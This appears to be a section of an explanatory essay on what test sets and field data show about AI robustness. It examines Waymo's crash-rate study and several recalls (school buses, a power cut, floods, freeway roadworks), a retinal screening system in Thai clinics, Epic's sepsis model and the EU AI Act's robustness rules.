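Researchers choose which real pictures go into a natural test set, and their choices can create part of its difficulty. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than that one, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so the photographs were hard mainly for that model and weaker ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a re-analysis of ImageNetV2 that attributes most of the original 11% to 14% loss of accuracy to a bias in how its makers selected pictures. Correcting for the bias left a loss of 3.6%. Real Blurry Images excludes photographs too blurred for anyone to name the object.

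A test on naturally occurring images can show whether a gain on simulated fog carries over to the real fog in the collection. It seldom gives the failure rate in use, because a deployed system receives a different mix of images. It also counts every mistake equally, whether a model confuses two breeds of terrier or misses a child in the road.

Rare conditions are especially hard to cover. Measuring the camera's 40% miss rate in foggy dusk to within about 5 points takes roughly 100 encounters. If foggy dusk makes up 0.1% of encounters, the tester has to record and label about 100,000 random encounters to get that many. Filming only on foggy evenings is much quicker, but those recordings are unlikely to include the rarest and most harmful cases, such as a child running out in front of the car, which testers cannot stage with a real child.

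## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed systems encounter cases that testers can't stage, as often as those cases actually occur and with real consequences. But records of their failures usually lack a comparison group. A company that stress-tests its software deploys the tested version, so nobody learns how an untested version would have performed in the same conditions. Field data are therefore better evidence of how often a system fails than of whether testing or data augmentation made it fail less.

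Driving has unusually good field data, because Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel as well as reporting their crashes.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared self-driving cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for both groups. During the study period, companies had to report almost any physical contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police.

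The researchers started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted a judgment if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

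Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. For human drivers, the researchers used police records of about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, which driverless Waymo cars didn't yet use.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo rate as % of human rate (95% interval) |
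|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32 (25–40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9 (2–37) |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60 (35–103) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39 (26–59) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119 (38–369) |
| Caused a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19 (11–32) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower. The second figure is based on only two crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 63% to 98%. For cyclists, Waymo's crash rate could plausibly be much lower than that of human drivers or more than three times as high. None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so an equally deadly fleet would have had about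 a one in three chance of recording none.

The overall result depends on the researchers' judgements, but only large errors in them would reverse it. Their sample contained 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if about 203 counted, but the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they left out. Counting only the 25 clear cases would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. The mix of cities matters little, since if human drivers had spread their miles over the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been about 3.8 per million and the reduction 67%.

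The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, its rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. The injury rate was lower partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't make a car "safe" in every sense. The president of IIHS described the result as holding "on a limited scale".

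Nobody has published Waymo's mileage by weather or light, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on edge cases. Two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads and 26 in the dark, but crash rates for those conditions cannot be calculated without the miles driven in them.

### Why a good average can hide repeated failures

Suppose robotaxis crash once per million miles on dry roads and human drivers crash four times. One mile in 100,000 is flooded, and on those miles robotaxis crash once every 100 miles and human drivers once every 1,000. Floods then add 0.1 crashes per million total miles to the robotaxis' rate and 0.01 to the human rate. The robotaxis crash ten times as often as human drivers on flooded roads, but their overall crash rate is still 73% lower.

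Crash rates leave out many failures, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Tsipursky (2026) makes this objection in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* and also mentions cars that block emergency crews. In July 2026, NHTSA warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

The crash study also ended in December 2024, and Waymo has since changed its software, expanded its fleet and begun driving on freeways. All the failures described below happened after the study ended, so they don't contradict its result, and its result doesn't show that such failures are rare.

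### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature designed to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, a software release that reached most of the fleet changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the school bus's way and moved it on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed.

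On 22 September, Waymo found the first known case by monitoring cars in service, so its tests before the release had missed the problem. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall report mentions "successful validation" before the installation but gives no details of the tests. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

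These failures were rare per mile. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in roughly two months is about one per 1.5 million miles, more than a century of driving for one person. But when NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it reasoned that with so many miles driven, there had probably been earlier, unreported incidents. The rate of violations per stopped bus encountered would be more informative, but the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters.

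Waymo's driverless cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin. An email from NHTSA to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), refers to 19 violations that the city's school district had documented by late November. Waymo tested its software with the district's own buses in December. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A short test with real buses can easily miss a remaining fault. If a repaired car still passes one stopped bus in 500, a test with 50 stops has a 90% chance of showing no failure.

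The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed one of the January incidents from video. In its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the wrong answer came from the human assistant.

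In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police don't cite every violation.

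### A city-wide power cut

In December 2025 a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's cars treat an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. With so many lights out, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for replies added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars park.

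The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and reports that they worked in smaller power cuts. The problem was the number of requests. If staff can answer 80 requests a minute, no car waits long when 60 arrive each minute. When 100 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After an hour 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction, even thousands of times, would not reveal this delay.

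Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free certain cars before others, which is hard if the company treats each car as independent. The closed-loop simulations described earlier mostly tested one automated car among simulated human drivers, so they also left out this kind of failure.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would revise its emergency procedures. It published this account days after the event, too early to show whether the changes work in another power cut of that size. The changes also add a risk, because a car that asks for confirmation less often will sometimes proceed when a person would have told it to wait.

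### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek. According to The Next Web, this happened because the software had no rule that made the car stop for water in its path.

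The car would have passed a test of its perception, since its sensors found the hazard. The failure came from how the software responded to a correct detection. Most of the image experiments in earlier sections would not have revealed it, because they measure only whether a model recognises what is in an image.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. As an interim measure, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This kind of repair restricts where a system operates without changing the system itself, and it works only if someone can predict the dangerous condition.

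A month later, on 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood warning. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Waymo then stopped its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio after the April incident. One Atlanta passenger told the local newspaper AJC (2026) that her car got stuck in water three times on a single trip, the first time after it entered a flooded car park while trying to pull over for safety. Pulling over is the standard fallback when a system meets conditions outside its limits, but in a flood the car also has to detect and avoid water as it does so.

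### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures at freeway roadworks show how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction because the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

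Waymo stopped freeway driving again and updated the software in June to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, three of them on the last day. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. A second recall on the same day as the first covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected.

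The June update didn't eliminate the failure, and these figures can't show whether it made the failure rarer. There were 13 listed events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the fleet had grown in between, and neither document gives the number of freeway miles the cars drove or closures they encountered. The failure rate per closure fell by more than half if the cars met three times as many closures in the autumn, but it rose if they met half as many.

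The 13 events in the spring happened on only three days, which also shows that failures in a fleet are not independent. Every car runs the same software, so a set of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. Trouble-free driving is weaker evidence for the same reason, since a thousand correct passes of one well-marked closure are closer to one test than to a thousand.

### Two medical systems

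Medical systems rarely have records as public as these, but researchers have studied a few in clinics. The best-known is a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It had matched specialists on stored images. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, describe how nurses used it in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms that weren't dark enough. Slow internet connections also delayed patients.

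Refusing a bad image is safer than guessing, but under the original procedure, a patient whose image the system refused had to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. The researchers changed the procedure so that specialists would first review the refused images. Accuracy on gradable images seems to have held up well. In a later trial at Thai primary-care sites with 7,651 patients, published in 2022, the system found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without it. The early problem was how many images the system refused, which a test on stored, usable photographs doesn't measure.

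Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across about 38,000 stays at a Michigan hospital. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

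Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis and of how early a warning must arrive to count. The study didn't test whether a stress test would have predicted the loss, or whether more varied training data would have prevented it. It does show that a hospital can't rely on a developer's score without checking the model on its own patients.

### The missing comparison group

Very few published studies relate stress-test scores or methods of data augmentation to the number of failures in use, and none of the cases above does. Waymo's low crash rate might be due largely to its simulations, or more to its sensors, maps, cautious choice of roads or remote staff. Comparing the cars with human drivers can't separate these causes, because human drivers differ from the cars in all of these respects.

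Comparing companies could also show whether better results on a common test go with lower crash rates. But developers don't share a common test, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because the other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

A direct experiment would put two versions of the software on the road, one trained with generated rare cases and one without. If one version had Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles and the other had 20% fewer, each would have to drive about 280 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is more than the 271.3 million miles Waymo's whole driverless fleet had covered by June 2026.

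Measuring a narrower outcome takes much less data. If the old software wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 100 and the new software one in 500, about 1,500 encounters with each version would be enough to detect the difference. Companies could run such comparisons without withholding a repair for long, because they already release updates in stages. Waymo's school-bus fix, for example, took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. If a company chose at random which cars to update first and recorded every encounter, it could compare the updated cars with those still waiting. Twelve days might still be too short to compare rare failures, but it could be long enough to compare common warning signs, such as a car starting to move while the bus's lights are flashing.

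Without a comparison group, researchers usually compare the same system before and after a change. The school-bus case shows the weakness of this design, since violations fall every summer regardless of the software. Floods are seasonal too. A company that restricts its service after a failure also reduces its exposure to the conditions that caused it, so a drop in incidents may come from the restriction rather than from a new training method introduced in the same month.

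### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where relevant, protected against adversarial examples. Developers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no particular stress test, so a developer could meet much of it with evidence from constructed cases alone. These duties have been delayed and will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate European vehicle rules. In the United States, Tsipursky reports that NHTSA is speeding up work on the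 first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, and argues that these should require manufacturers to demonstrate what a car does in exceptional situations.
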